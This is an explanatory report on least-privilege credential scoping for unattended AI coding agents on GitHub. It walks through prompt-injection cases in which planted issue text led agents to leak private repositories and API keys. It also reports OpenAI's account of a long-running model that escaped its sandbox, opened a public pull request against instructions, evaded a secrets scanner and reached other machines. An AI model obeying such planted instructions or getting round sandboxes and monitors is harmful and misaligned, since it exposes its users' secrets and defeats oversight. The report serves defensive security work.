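# Permission scoping and pre-launch checks for unattended AI agents with repository credentials

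## What can a repository credential do, and what changes when an AI agent runs unattended?

A repository stores a software project's files and a record of every change to them. Most teams keep theirs on a code-hosting platform such as GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket. A branch is a separate line of work within a repository. A developer can create one and change files on it without affecting the main branch, from which the team usually builds its software. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main one, and colleagues read the changes before somebody accepts them.

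Programs do this kind of work too. A program sends the platform a token, a secret string that works much like a password, and the platform accepts or refuses each request based on what the token allows. For a long time most of these programs were scripts that did the same few things every time they ran. With an AI agent, a language model chooses the actions, so nobody can list in advance everything the agent will try. Given a task, it reads the code, decides what to change, runs commands, pushes a branch (uploads it to the platform) and opens the pull request. A person can still limit in advance what the platform will let the agent do. Permission scoping means choosing a credential that allows what the task requires and as little else as possible, and a pre-launch check tests that credential before the agent starts.

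### What a supervising person catches

Many coding agents ask before they act, and how often they ask depends on the product and its settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific workflows in which an agent reads logs and edits files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, since such a write could change its own permission settings. It must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has switched off confirmation of routine commands. The developers call the setting without any confirmation "autopilot" and have not moved any class of action to it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, also asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It requires active supervision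 on sensitive sites such as email and refuses some high-risk tasks.

A person watching the agent can notice when it is about to push to the wrong repository or run a command that does far more than the task requires. They may also notice the agent's plan change oddly just after it reads a bug report or a web page. This can be a sign of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads to get the agent to follow them. If the platform refuses a request because the agent lacks permission, the person can supply the missing permission so that the work can continue.

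In an unattended run, no person approves the agent's actions before they take effect. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, gives as its example of full autonomy a bot that chose and published posts in a loop with no human check. An agent counts as semi-autonomous if it works within a task that a user delegated but issues consequential commands without approval for each one. Both kinds of agent run unattended. The registry's coders classify an agent by the authority it exercised in the event, regardless of how the product is advertised. This seems right, because the same coding agent may ask for approval in one run and act without it in another.

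Supervision is an imperfect safeguard, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that the user's own review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 (the two groups overlap), the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Because such reports collect failures, they show how approval prompts fail but not how often they work. Users also want fewer interruptions. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two more preferred them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample was small and consisted mostly of veteran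 programmers, but the result fits a broader finding from research on security warnings, reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), that a prompt does not ensure that the user understands the request.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests that platforms could give agents less freedom on high-risk tasks and more on routine ones. Nobody yet knows whether this would preserve productivity or whether developers would find ways around it, and the paper calls for studies of both.

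So an unattended run gives up a check that already missed things. *Let the Agent Do It?* summarises interviews with developers that found four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards. An overnight run has no real-time monitoring. Review afterwards is still possible, and it works tolerably well for code because a pull request waits until somebody reads it. But a deleted branch, a changed setting or a push to another repository doesn't appear in a pull request, and someone may discover it only after the harm has happened. To prevent that harm, a team has only the controls it set before the run, and the credential is a large part of those.

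### GitHub's credential types

GitHub limits older tokens with scopes, which are broad categories of access such as `repo`. It limits newer tokens with narrower permissions, each of which grants one level of access to one kind of resource, such as write access to pull requests.

The classic token is GitHub's older personal access token. It acts as the user who created it, so the agent's comments and pull requests appear under that person's name. GitHub refers users to *Scopes for OAuth apps* for the list of scopes the token can have. A coding task nearly always needs the `repo` scope, which grants "full access to public and private repositories including read and write access to code". This scope also covers webhooks (automatic messages that the platform sends to an outside address when something happens in a repository), the list of collaborators, invitations, and the statuses of commits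 and deployments. Beyond repositories, it covers an organisation's projects, team memberships and webhooks. No scope on the list allows a token to read private code without also allowing it to change that code.

The `repo` scope does not allow a token to delete a repository, which requires `delete_repo`, or to add or change workflow files, which requires `workflow`. Workflow files define what GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs. A token without `workflow` can still commit a workflow file if an identical one exists at the same path on another branch.

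Scopes can't limit a classic personal access token to specific repositories. The closest option is `public_repo`, which excludes private repositories. A classic token with the `repo` scope can access every repository its owner can, as GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* warns, and it doesn't have to expire. GitHub removes personal access tokens that have gone unused for a year, but a token that an agent uses every night won't be removed this way.

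GitHub offers fine-grained tokens to address this. A fine-grained token also acts as the user who created it, but that user picks a single owner (a person or an organisation), then the repositories, then a level of access for each kind of resource. At launch, GitHub counted more than 50 permissions and gave the example of a token that can read issues but not the code or anything else. Every fine-grained token can also read all public repositories. An organisation can require its approval for each token, and until it approves one, that token can read only public resources. The creator can choose an expiry date or no expiry, unless the organisation sets a maximum lifetime. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* gives 366 days as the default maximum.

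Fine-grained tokens have limitations that lead people to go back to classic ones. According to GitHub, a fine-grained token cannot be used to contribute to public repositories where its owner is not a member, to access repositories as an outside collaborator, or to access several organisations at once. An agent that submits patches under its owner's name to open-source projects the owner does not belong to may therefore be given a classic token, with the broader access it carries.

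Some "fine-grained" permissions are also broad. *Fine-grained repository permissions* lists the administration permission as covering a repository's settings, access, rules, visibility, transfer and deletion. Until October 2026, a program that only needed to create repositories had to hold this permission. GitHub (2026) then added a separate permission for creating repositories, and acknowledged that administrators might previously have rejected an app or had to give it more access than it needed.

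An installation token, by contrast, belongs to a GitHub App rather than a user. A GitHub App is an integration that acts under its own identity, and an organisation can install it on some or all of its repositories. A program requesting a token may name up to 500 repositories and a list of permissions, but neither can exceed what the app already has. If the request names no repositories, the token covers all those in the installation, and if it names no permissions, the token gets all of the app's permissions.

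The installation token expires after one hour. GitHub (2026) confirmed in October that its new token format does not change this limit or the repository limits. The new tokens are about 520 characters long, up from 40, so older software may truncate them or fail to redact them in logs.

A token that lasts an hour will expire before an overnight run ends, so a program has to request new ones during the run. That program authenticates as the app with the app's private key. If the agent can read the key, it can keep requesting tokens itself, and the one-hour expiry no longer limits how long it has access.

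GitHub Actions gives each job in a workflow its own installation token, called `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The token belongs to an app that GitHub installs on the repository when someone enables Actions, and it works only in the repository that contains the workflow. The workflow file can narrow the token's permissions further. The token expires when the job ends, or at the latest after six hours on GitHub-hosted machines and 24 hours on self-hosted ones. It is often the narrowest credential available for an agent that works in one repository.

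If an agent pushes code with `GITHUB_TOKEN`, GitHub does not start the workflows that a push would normally trigger. This rule exists to prevent endless loops, but it also means that automatic tests may never run on an unattended agent's code. GitHub's *Authentication in a workflow* also warns that any action in the job (a reusable component, often from a third party) can use the token even if the workflow never passes it to the action.

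SSH keys are another kind of credential. The user keeps a private key on a machine and registers the matching public key with GitHub. Git, the program that records and transfers changes, then uses the private key to fetch and push. A user's own key carries that user's permissions in every repository. It has no scopes to limit those permissions, and it lasts until somebody removes it.

A deploy key belongs to one repository instead of a person. According to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*, it is read-only by default, but with write access it can perform the same actions as an organisation member with admin access. It has no expiry date and keeps working after the person who created it has left the project. Neither a deploy key nor a personal SSH key can open a pull request, because that requires GitHub's programming interface (its API), which SSH does not reach. These keys matter here mostly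 because one is often already on a developer's machine, where an agent running under the developer's account can use it without anyone having decided that it should.

GitLab has personal access tokens with broad scopes such as `api` and `read_api`. GitLab's *Limit credential exposure with fine-grained personal access tokens* announces tokens that set create, read, update and delete rights separately for each kind of resource. Atlassian's Bitbucket offers access tokens for a single repository, a project or a whole workspace, and API tokens that belong to a user's account.

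### Effective authority

The grant on a token is only an upper limit. GitHub gives the example of the scope `admin:org`, which sounds like control over an organisation: if the token's owner is not an owner of the organisation, the token gives no administrative access to it. What counts is the effective authority, meaning what the credential can actually do once every limit has applied. With a user's token, an operation succeeds only if five conditions hold together:

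A = G ∩ C ∩ R ∩ P ∩ B

Each letter stands for a set of operations, where an operation is an action at a particular place, such as a push to one branch of one repository. The sign ∩ means what the sets have in common. A is the effective authority. G contains the operations that the token's scopes or permissions grant, and C contains the operations in repositories that the token covers. R contains the operations that the owner's role allows, P contains those that organisation policy allows, and B contains those that no branch rule forbids.

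Roles range roughly from read through write to admin, and a person can have a different role in each repository. An organisation can also bar a whole type of credential. If it bars classic tokens, every request made to it with one fails with error 403, whatever the token's scopes. If members sign in through a company's single sign-on system, a personal token also needs authorisation for that organisation before it works there. GitHub doesn't require this authorisation for an installation token. A branch rule is a platform setting that restricts who may change a branch and how, whatever their token allows. A typical rule allows changes to the main branch only through a pull request that another person has approved.

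Because the result is an intersection, a team can narrow it by shrinking any of the sets. It can limit even a classic token by shrinking R, which means creating a separate GitHub account for the agent (GitHub calls this a machine user) and giving that account access to only one repository. Authority can also grow while the token stays the same. If the owner becomes an administrator of ten more repositories, R grows, and a classic token created last year can do more than it could when it was new. Since the token itself hasn't changed, nobody has a reason to review it.

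The formula describes a single operation at a single moment, but a sequence of operations can change the sets. Anyone who can administer a repository can usually edit its branch rules, so the holder of a credential with that power can remove a rule and then make the push it forbade. Some rules already exempt administrators. B is therefore a firm limit only for a credential that cannot edit the rule and is not exempt from it.

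For an installation token R drops out, since there is no human owner whose role could apply:

A = G ∩ C ∩ P ∩ B

Here G cannot exceed the permissions that the app received, and C cannot exceed the repositories of the installation. The token does not gain permissions when someone is promoted or stop working when someone leaves, but it also is not limited by any person's own access. Suppose an organisation has approved an app with administration rights on all its repositories. If a personal token had the same grant but its owner could only write code, the token could only write code too. An installation token has no such limit, so any restriction has to come from the app's own permissions or from the request for the token.

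### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent runs every night on one repository, the target. It fixes warnings from a linter, a program that flags untidy or suspicious code, and opens pull requests with the fixes. The agent uses the personal token of someone who can write to 40 repositories, all in one organisation, and administers six of them. The target is not one of the six. A rule on its main branch allows changes only through a pull request with an approving review. The organisation permits both classic and fine-grained tokens.

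The task only requires reading the code in the target repository, pushing a new branch there, and opening a pull request. Suppose the owner can choose between a classic token with the `repo` scope and a fine-grained token limited to the target repository, with write access to contents and pull requests.

| Operation | Classic token | Fine-grained token |
|---|---|---|
| Push a new branch to the target | Yes | Yes |
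| Open a pull request in the target | Yes | Yes |
| Push straight to the target's main branch | No, branch rule | No, branch rule |
| Write a new workflow file in the target | No, scope missing | No, permission missing |
| Delete a colleague's unprotected branch in the target | Yes | Yes |
| Approve a colleague's pull request in the target | Yes | Yes |
| Push to the other 39 repositories | Yes, where no branch rule forbids it | No, not covered |
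| Add a collaborator or webhook in the six | Yes | No, not covered |
| Add a collaborator in the other 34 | No, owner's role | No, owner's role |
| Delete one of the six repositories | No, scope missing | No, not covered |

With the classic token, 39 of the 40 repositories the agent can reach have nothing to do with the task. The table understates the risk in the six repositories that the owner administers, because there the agent could also edit the branch rules and so allow itself an action the table marks "no". In the other 34, the owner's modest role imposes some of the limits that the token does not.

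The fine-grained token removes all of that but still grants more access than the task needs. Write access to contents covers branches, tags and releases, and GitHub offers no narrower permission, such as a right to push new branches only. The agent could therefore delete a colleague's unfinished branch or publish a release. Write access to pull requests includes reviews. Since the token acts as its owner, the agent could approve somebody else's pull request in the owner's name and so satisfy the rule meant to ensure that a human reads the change.

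When the agent opens pull requests under the owner's identity, however, GitHub treats the owner as their author. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, so another colleague has to do it. If the agent used an installation token, the app would be the author and the owner could review the work.

Even a careful person can grant an agent too much access by following a template. GitHub provides a ready-made link for a token to "update code and open a pull request". That description seems to fit an agent that fixes linter warnings, but the link also includes write access to workflow files, which the agent does not need. GitHub tells users in the accompanying text to remove that permission if they do not need it.

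### Too little and too much

A credential with too little authority stops the run. This is a nuisance when a user is present, but the user can fix it. GitHub advises developers to handle cases where a user grants less access than an application requested, and notes that the application can always send the user through authorisation again. An agent running unattended overnight has no user to send. If the token in the example lacked write access to pull requests, the agent would read the code, fix the warnings, push its branch and then fail at the last step, opening the pull request, with the night's computing already used.

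This can happen even if the token's creator made no mistake. When an organisation sets a maximum lifetime, GitHub blocks tokens that exceed it from the organisation but does not revoke them, and it says members learn of this when their requests fail. A token that worked last night can therefore fail tonight because somebody changed a policy. An agent that is refused access may also try another way in, such as an SSH key it finds on the same machine. An owner who discovers the failed run in the morning can easily switch to a broader token, which will almost certainly work, and this is a common way for agents to end up with too much authority.

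*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder in 1975, includes the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program or user should get only the privileges the job requires, mainly because this limits the damage from accidents and errors. Another of the paper's principles, fail-safe defaults, holds that a system should start from no access and grant exceptions, as a fine-grained token does for private code. Any part of an agent's effective authority that the task doesn't need is excess. The agent can misuse this excess by mistake, and anyone who manages to plant an instruction in what the agent reads can exploit it.

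GitLab gives the example of a maintainer of 20 projects whose single token can read source code, change pipelines (automated build and test jobs) and decrypt stored secrets in all of them. GitLab's concern is a leaked token, but a misled agent already holds the token. A person supervising the agent might stop it after the first push to the wrong project, whereas an unattended agent can repeat the mistake in all 20 before anyone notices.

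Least privilege takes work, which is why broad tokens are so common. Someone has to work out what each task needs and renew the tokens when they expire. GitHub caps fine-grained tokens at 50 per user, so the owner in the example could give each of the 40 repositories its own token and have ten left for everything else. GitHub recommends a GitHub App for automation on that scale, which takes more setup. A broad token takes no extra work to create and produces no error message afterwards. The linter agent would open the same pull requests with a broad or a narrow token, and the owner couldn't tell from the log of a successful run which one it was using.

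## What has gone wrong when AI agents held repository credentials?

In most of the documented cases from 2025 and 2026, security researchers demonstrated that an outsider could take control of an agent and use its credentials. A large survey of GitHub also found outsiders attempting such attacks on real projects, but could not establish whether any had succeeded. Nearly all the attacks rely on prompt injection. At least one real incident involved no attack on the agent.

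### How prompt injection works

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. For example, an agent set up to label issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a repository's page, receives the developer's instruction followed by the text of the issue. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains that the model can't reliably tell the two apart. If a stranger writes in the issue that the agent should also publish its access token, the agent may do so. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instruction in material the agent will read instead of giving it to the agent directly.

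Anyone with an account can usually open an issue in a public repository, so an attacker needs no special access. When the agent acts on the attacker's text, GitHub receives a valid token and a request that the token permits, with nothing in the request to show that the attacker prompted it.

InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) compares this attack with SQL injection, an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Developers solved that problem by keeping commands separate from data. A Hacker News commenter quoted in the article argues that the same separation can't work for language models, because the user's text is meant to be an instruction. The objection is strong for coding agents, since an agent that fixes bugs has to take some direction from the bug report.

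### Private repositories within reach

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) describes an early demonstration of an attack through the GitHub MCP server. This server lets an AI assistant work with GitHub using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server uses the user's account, so the assistant can read any private repository the user can.

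The user in the demonstration had one public and one private repository and used Anthropic's Claude Desktop app. The researchers posted an issue in the public repository. In it, they claimed that the project's author deserved more recognition and asked the agent to read the README file (the introductory page) of every repository the author had. The agent did so and leaked private information.

Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The researchers told DevClass (*Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*) that the problem was architectural and that the server's code had no flaw to fix. Users could avoid the problem by checking each action, but the researchers suspected that many had chosen "always allow", the setting that an unattended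 run requires by definition.

A pre-launch check would have caught this case just by comparing the repositories the credential covered with the one the task concerned. If the token had been limited to the public repository, the agent would have had no private data to leak.

In October 2025, a researcher demonstrated CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat, which answers developers' questions about code. Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025), which covers this demonstration despite its headline, reports that the assistant works with the permissions of whoever asks. If a developer asked about a pull request that contained hidden instructions, the assistant could search that developer's private repositories for keys and source code. VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private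 repositories* reports that GitHub closed the route the data left by. Because nobody had issued a token for the task, a pre-launch check would have had to cover everything the developer's account could read.

In July 2026, Noma Security reported a similar leak, which it named GitLost, this time from an agent that ran without supervision. The agent ran in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature in which an AI agent carries out repository tasks that a team has described in ordinary text. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the workflow Noma tested started when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and body, and posted a comment in reply. It also had read access to other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

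Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository, written to look like a request from a sales executive. After GitHub's automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files of one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. GitHub had protections against this kind of leak, but they failed.

In *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, points out that the attack required no write access to anything private. A pre-launch check for dangerous write permissions alone would therefore have passed this workflow. Read access to private code became dangerous because the agent could also reply in public.

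Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) treats the workflow as a configuration mistake. That is right if the agent only had to answer questions about the public repository. In that case, comparing the access it had with the access it needed would have exposed the mistake. But a team might have given the agent access to private repositories on purpose, so that it could answer questions that depend on their code. The comparison would then find no excess access, and the leak would still work. To catch it, a check would have to establish whether the same run reads strangers' text, reads private code and posts in public, all of which a person can determine from the configuration.

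Noma recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, limiting what they can post publicly, and keeping users' text separate from the agents' instructions.

Accounts of GitHub's response conflict. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma proposed a documentation warning about sharing keys between repositories, which GitHub had not added. Forkast reports that GitHub updated its documentation but issued no security advisory. The reports may describe different times. Either way, a team that uses the feature has to check for this combination itself.

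### Other credentials within reach

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three agents that run in GitHub Actions. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three vendors confirmed the findings. The researchers put instructions in pull request titles, issues and comments. Two of the agents started automatically when such text arrived, while Copilot started only after a person assigned it the issue.

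Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* lists the leaked credentials. Several were keys to a model provider's service, and anyone who holds such a key can use the model at the owner's expense.

| Agent | Credentials exposed | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic API key, `GITHUB_TOKEN` | $100 | Rated it 9.4 out of 10 for severity; blocked one tool |
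| Gemini CLI Action | Gemini API key | $1,337 | Added warnings to the model's instructions |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Four, including `GITHUB_TOKEN` and a Copilot token | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation |

GitHub had built three layers of protection around its agent, and all three failed. In March it published a plan for more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall on outgoing traffic. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's and Anthropic's fixes were also incomplete. Google's agent still had the same tools after its fix. Anthropic had removed one tool instead of allowing only those a security review needs, although Guan had not attempted a full attack on the repaired version.

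A check on the GitHub token's permissions would have missed much of this, because an Anthropic or Gemini key can be on the same machine however narrow the permissions of `GITHUB_TOKEN` are. The useful check is to list every secret that the agent's commands could read. The agent's program needs the model key to run, so the team can't delete every secret and has to keep that key away from the commands that the model chooses.

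An agent can also reach credentials that are not on its own machine. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* examines the Copilot agent that GitHub released as a preview in May 2025. The agent pushes its work to a branch in the same repository, and Khan warns that workflows on such branches run in a privileged context. The agent could also modify workflow files. A push might therefore start a job with secrets that nobody gave to the agent. Checking whether the agent's credential can change workflow files, and which workflows its pushes would start, would reveal this danger.

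Elad Meged of Novee Security presented another set of attacks in August 2026. He tested Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own repositories. Witts (2026) notes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged used the default configurations, so the vendors could not blame careless users.

Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a GitHub issue led Claude Code to run an attacker's commands and give up GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Meged found three such vulnerabilities, the second and third after Anthropic had fixed the one before. The first attack succeeded even though the agent's commands had to pass 23 security checks.

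The attack on Gemini CLI also exposed credentials and could have let an attacker tamper with software that other people install. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned how the agent decides what to trust when no person is present.

The Codex workflow ran the agent twice, the second time with more privileges. Both runs used the same workspace, so an attacker's instructions could pass from the first to the second. Examining each run's credential separately would have missed this, because the attack did not require the first run to have excessive permissions. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs.

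Witts reports that the vendors have patched all of these flaws. The patches do not fix workflows that other teams built in the same way, and Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. A scope check would not have found the flaws, which were in the software around the model, but it could have reduced what an attacker gained from them. Novee urges teams to limit token permissions for that reason.

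### A model that ignored its instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when employees used a model that can work on its own for very long periods. One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the chat service the company uses, but the model followed the contest's instructions and submitted them as a pull request on GitHub.

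OpenAI ran the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and opened a pull request on the public repository. Earlier models had given up at that point.

The contest's instructions were ordinary guidance for contestants that conflicted with what the user wanted, and nobody had planted them to mislead an agent. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it. OpenAI reports no further harm. Still, a team cannot count on undoing this kind of mistake, because people may read a pull request before the team closes it.

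OpenAI does not say which credential the model used. The task needed no write access to GitHub because the results were supposed to go only to Slack, so any write access found by a pre-launch check would have been more than the task needed. With a fine-grained token, the model probably couldn't have opened the pull request unless the token's owner was a member of the contest's repository. But if the model picked up a credential after leaving the sandbox, checking its credentials at launch would not have helped.

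In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated them. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then found a way past the scanner and said openly that it was doing so. OpenAI argues from such cases that approving or blocking single actions is not enough, because each action may look acceptable when the whole sequence does not.

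OpenAI paused internal access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor.

Some of the minor incidents came close to accidental damage. In one, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began connecting to other machines under its owner's name. It also tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. In another, the model's commands kept hanging, and it issued one that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but that command timed out before taking effect. Neither case involved an attacker, and the damage the model could do depended on its user's access.

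OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the safeguards itself, and the report covers only a short period of limited use.

### How often people try to attack agents on GitHub

An agent can read text that GitHub does not display to human readers. A maintainer (someone who looks after the project) may see an ordinary bug report while the maintainer's agent reads the same report with extra instructions. Researchers' demonstrations can't show how often anyone tries this on a real project. In a November 2026 study, Nakibly and Babo searched for such hidden text.

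They examined about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. About 95 million of these were issues and pull requests, covering every public one created between June and September 2026. The rest came from an archive that goes back to August 2025 but records only part of GitHub's activity. They also scanned the README files of the two million repositories with the most stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark or "like".

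About 4.9 million of the issues, pull requests and comments contained hidden text. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent. More than half of those were text that GitHub had copied from a project's own templates. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281.

Most of these were harmless. In 1,519, projects were coordinating their own agents, for instance by leaving a hidden note that one agent had already claimed a task. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, such as the language of its reviews, and 345 restricted agents or asked them to identify themselves. Only 43 were attacks, about one per 3.3 million items. The README files of four more repositories contained attacks.

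Attackers wrote 19 of the 43 texts to steal secrets, 16 to make the agent do something else for their benefit, and eight to change the agent's verdict on an issue or pull request. More than half of the texts addressed an agent that the project itself ran, and nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the workflow first. Of the 43 texts, 19 targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

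The owner of a small game project let a coding agent build features that users requested. One user's request for a new command also contained a hidden instruction to award that user a million points and keep this quiet during review. The attack did not involve secrets, and even the narrowest token that let the agent write code would have let it comply.

Nakibly and Babo did not observe whether any attack succeeded. They replayed all 43 attacks offline with five models, using imitation tools that recorded what each model tried to do. Four models never carried out the attacker's instruction. The fifth, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest, did so in eight of the 43 attacks. Teams tend to choose small, fast models for agents that read every new issue, so its result matters more than any of the other four. But the test ran each model only once per attack and did not reproduce the projects'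 real defences.

The low count does not mean that the risk is low for every project. The study covers only hidden text, not instructions that an attacker writes in plain sight. Some attempts may have come from security researchers, as six of the 43 sent data to services that researchers often use. On November 10, 34 of the 43 were still online with the hidden text intact, and an agent can read them even in an issue that the maintainers have closed.

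The study makes three recommendations:

- Agents that read issues should get no secrets and no write access they don't need. Teams should set each workflow's token permissions explicitly, and a model's verdict should never be enough on its own to pass a security check.
- An agent or script that acts on a hidden note should first verify who wrote it. The researchers found 47 notes in ten projects that recorded approvals, readiness to merge or skipped checks, and anyone who can comment could post an imitation. They had not seen an attacker copy a project's real notes.
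- Projects should filter hidden text by author. Removing all of it stopped every attack in the replay, but it would also break the notes that projects leave for their own agents.

### Four causes

The cases have four main causes, and some cases have more than one.

| Cause | Cases | Would a check on the token's scope have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| The token was too broad | GitHub MCP server; CamoLeak, where the user's whole account was in reach; GitLost, if the task needed only the public repository | Yes, by comparing the repositories in reach with those the task needs |
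| Other credentials were in reach | The three agents of April 2026; Claude Code and Gemini CLI in August; workflows that Copilot's push could start | No, unless it also lists every other secret and every workflow the agent can start |
| A narrow token met untrusted text | Forged verdicts; the hidden points award; Codex; GitLost, if the task did need the private repositories | No, because the agent misuses access that it needs |
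| The agent exceeded its instructions | OpenAI's model | Only if the forbidden action required access that the task did not |

A scope check works best against the first cause, because the team can see the excess permissions before the agent starts. For the second, the team has to examine the machine and the workflows as well as the token. Studies of agents' settings files suggest that secrets left there are easy to overlook.

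Untrusted text is harder to deal with. An agent that labels issues must have permission to set labels, so an attacker who persuades it to set the wrong one needs no further permissions. The team can reduce the damage by ensuring that no label can lead to something more serious, such as a merge. It can also keep strangers' text away from agents with valuable access, though this is difficult when the agent's job is to respond to strangers.

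Removing unneeded access helps when an agent exceeds its instructions but stays within its token's permissions. If the agent looks for a way around the barriers, as OpenAI's model did, removing access helps only while the barriers hold, which in OpenAI's case was an hour.

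## How can the permissions a task needs be worked out in advance?

A task's needed set is the list of permissions and repositories the agent must have to complete it. The linter agent's steps are already known, but it is less obvious which GitHub permissions they require, or what else the agent will need on a night when something unusual happens. To find out, a team can look up the permissions, watch a trial run, or remove permissions and see whether the task still succeeds.

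### Looking up each operation

GitHub's reference pages list the permissions that each endpoint requires. An endpoint is an address in GitHub's API for one kind of operation, such as opening a pull request. Since August 2023, GitHub has also included these permissions in its replies to programs that use a fine-grained token or act through a GitHub App. They appear in a header (a labelled line sent with a reply) called `X-Accepted-GitHub-Permissions`. A different header, `X-OAuth-Scopes`, lists the scopes a classic token has rather than what the endpoint requires.

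GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* explains the format. Commas join permissions that the request needs together, and semicolons separate alternative sets. For example, `pull_requests=read,contents=read; issues=read,contents=read` means the token needs read access to contents and to either pull requests or issues.

Suppose the linter agent also reads the comments on its earlier pull requests to avoid proposing a fix that a colleague has already rejected. The header values below are GitHub's examples of the format, matched here to the agent's steps. A real endpoint may return different values.

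| Step | Permissions required |
|---|---|
| Read a file | `contents=read` |
| Read earlier comments | `pull_requests=read,contents=read; issues=read,contents=read` |
| Push a new branch with Git | Write access to contents (Git returns no such header) |
| Open a pull request | `pull_requests=write,contents=read` |

Only access to the comments can be granted in two ways, through read access to either pull requests or issues. The agent already needs write access to pull requests, which includes read access, so choosing issues would add a permission it doesn't need. The smallest set of permissions is therefore `contents=write` and `pull_requests=write`, on one repository.

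In general, the team picks one alternative for each endpoint and takes the union:

N = S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ

Here N is the list of permissions, k is the number of endpoints and each S is the alternative chosen for one endpoint. If the same permission appears at two levels, the higher one counts. A program can try every combination, since ten endpoints with two alternatives each give only 1,024. It shouldn't always take the first alternative, because GitHub lists read access to issues first for reading a repository's issue comments, and that is the wrong choice for the linter agent.

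Counting permissions doesn't always identify the safest combination. To list a project's collaborators, a token needs `repository_projects=write` or `organization_projects=admin`. Each is a single permission, but the second grants administrative access to projects across the organisation. A person should rank the alternatives by what they expose before a program counts them.

The header also doesn't cover the role that a token's owner needs or any branch rules, and it helps only if somebody knows which requests the agent will make. Those requests can all be listed if the agent can act on GitHub only through a few fixed commands, such as "open a pull request". But if it can type any command and use the token directly, any list is a guess about what a language model will decide to do.

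### Watching a trial run

GitHub Security Lab publishes actions-permissions, a pair of tools called the monitor and the advisor, for jobs that run in GitHub Actions. The monitor starts at the beginning of a job and passes the job's web traffic through a local proxy, a program that forwards requests and can record them. The monitor notes which requests use the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN`, works out the permissions they require and recommends a minimal list when the job ends. The advisor combines the results of several runs.

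StepSecurity, which makes security tools for GitHub Actions, offers a similar tool called Harden-Runner. It observes a job's calls to GitHub's API and recommends token permissions based on the address and type of each request. In both cases, the team can copy the recommendation into the workflow file.

There are many excess permissions for such tools to correct. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a count in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed.

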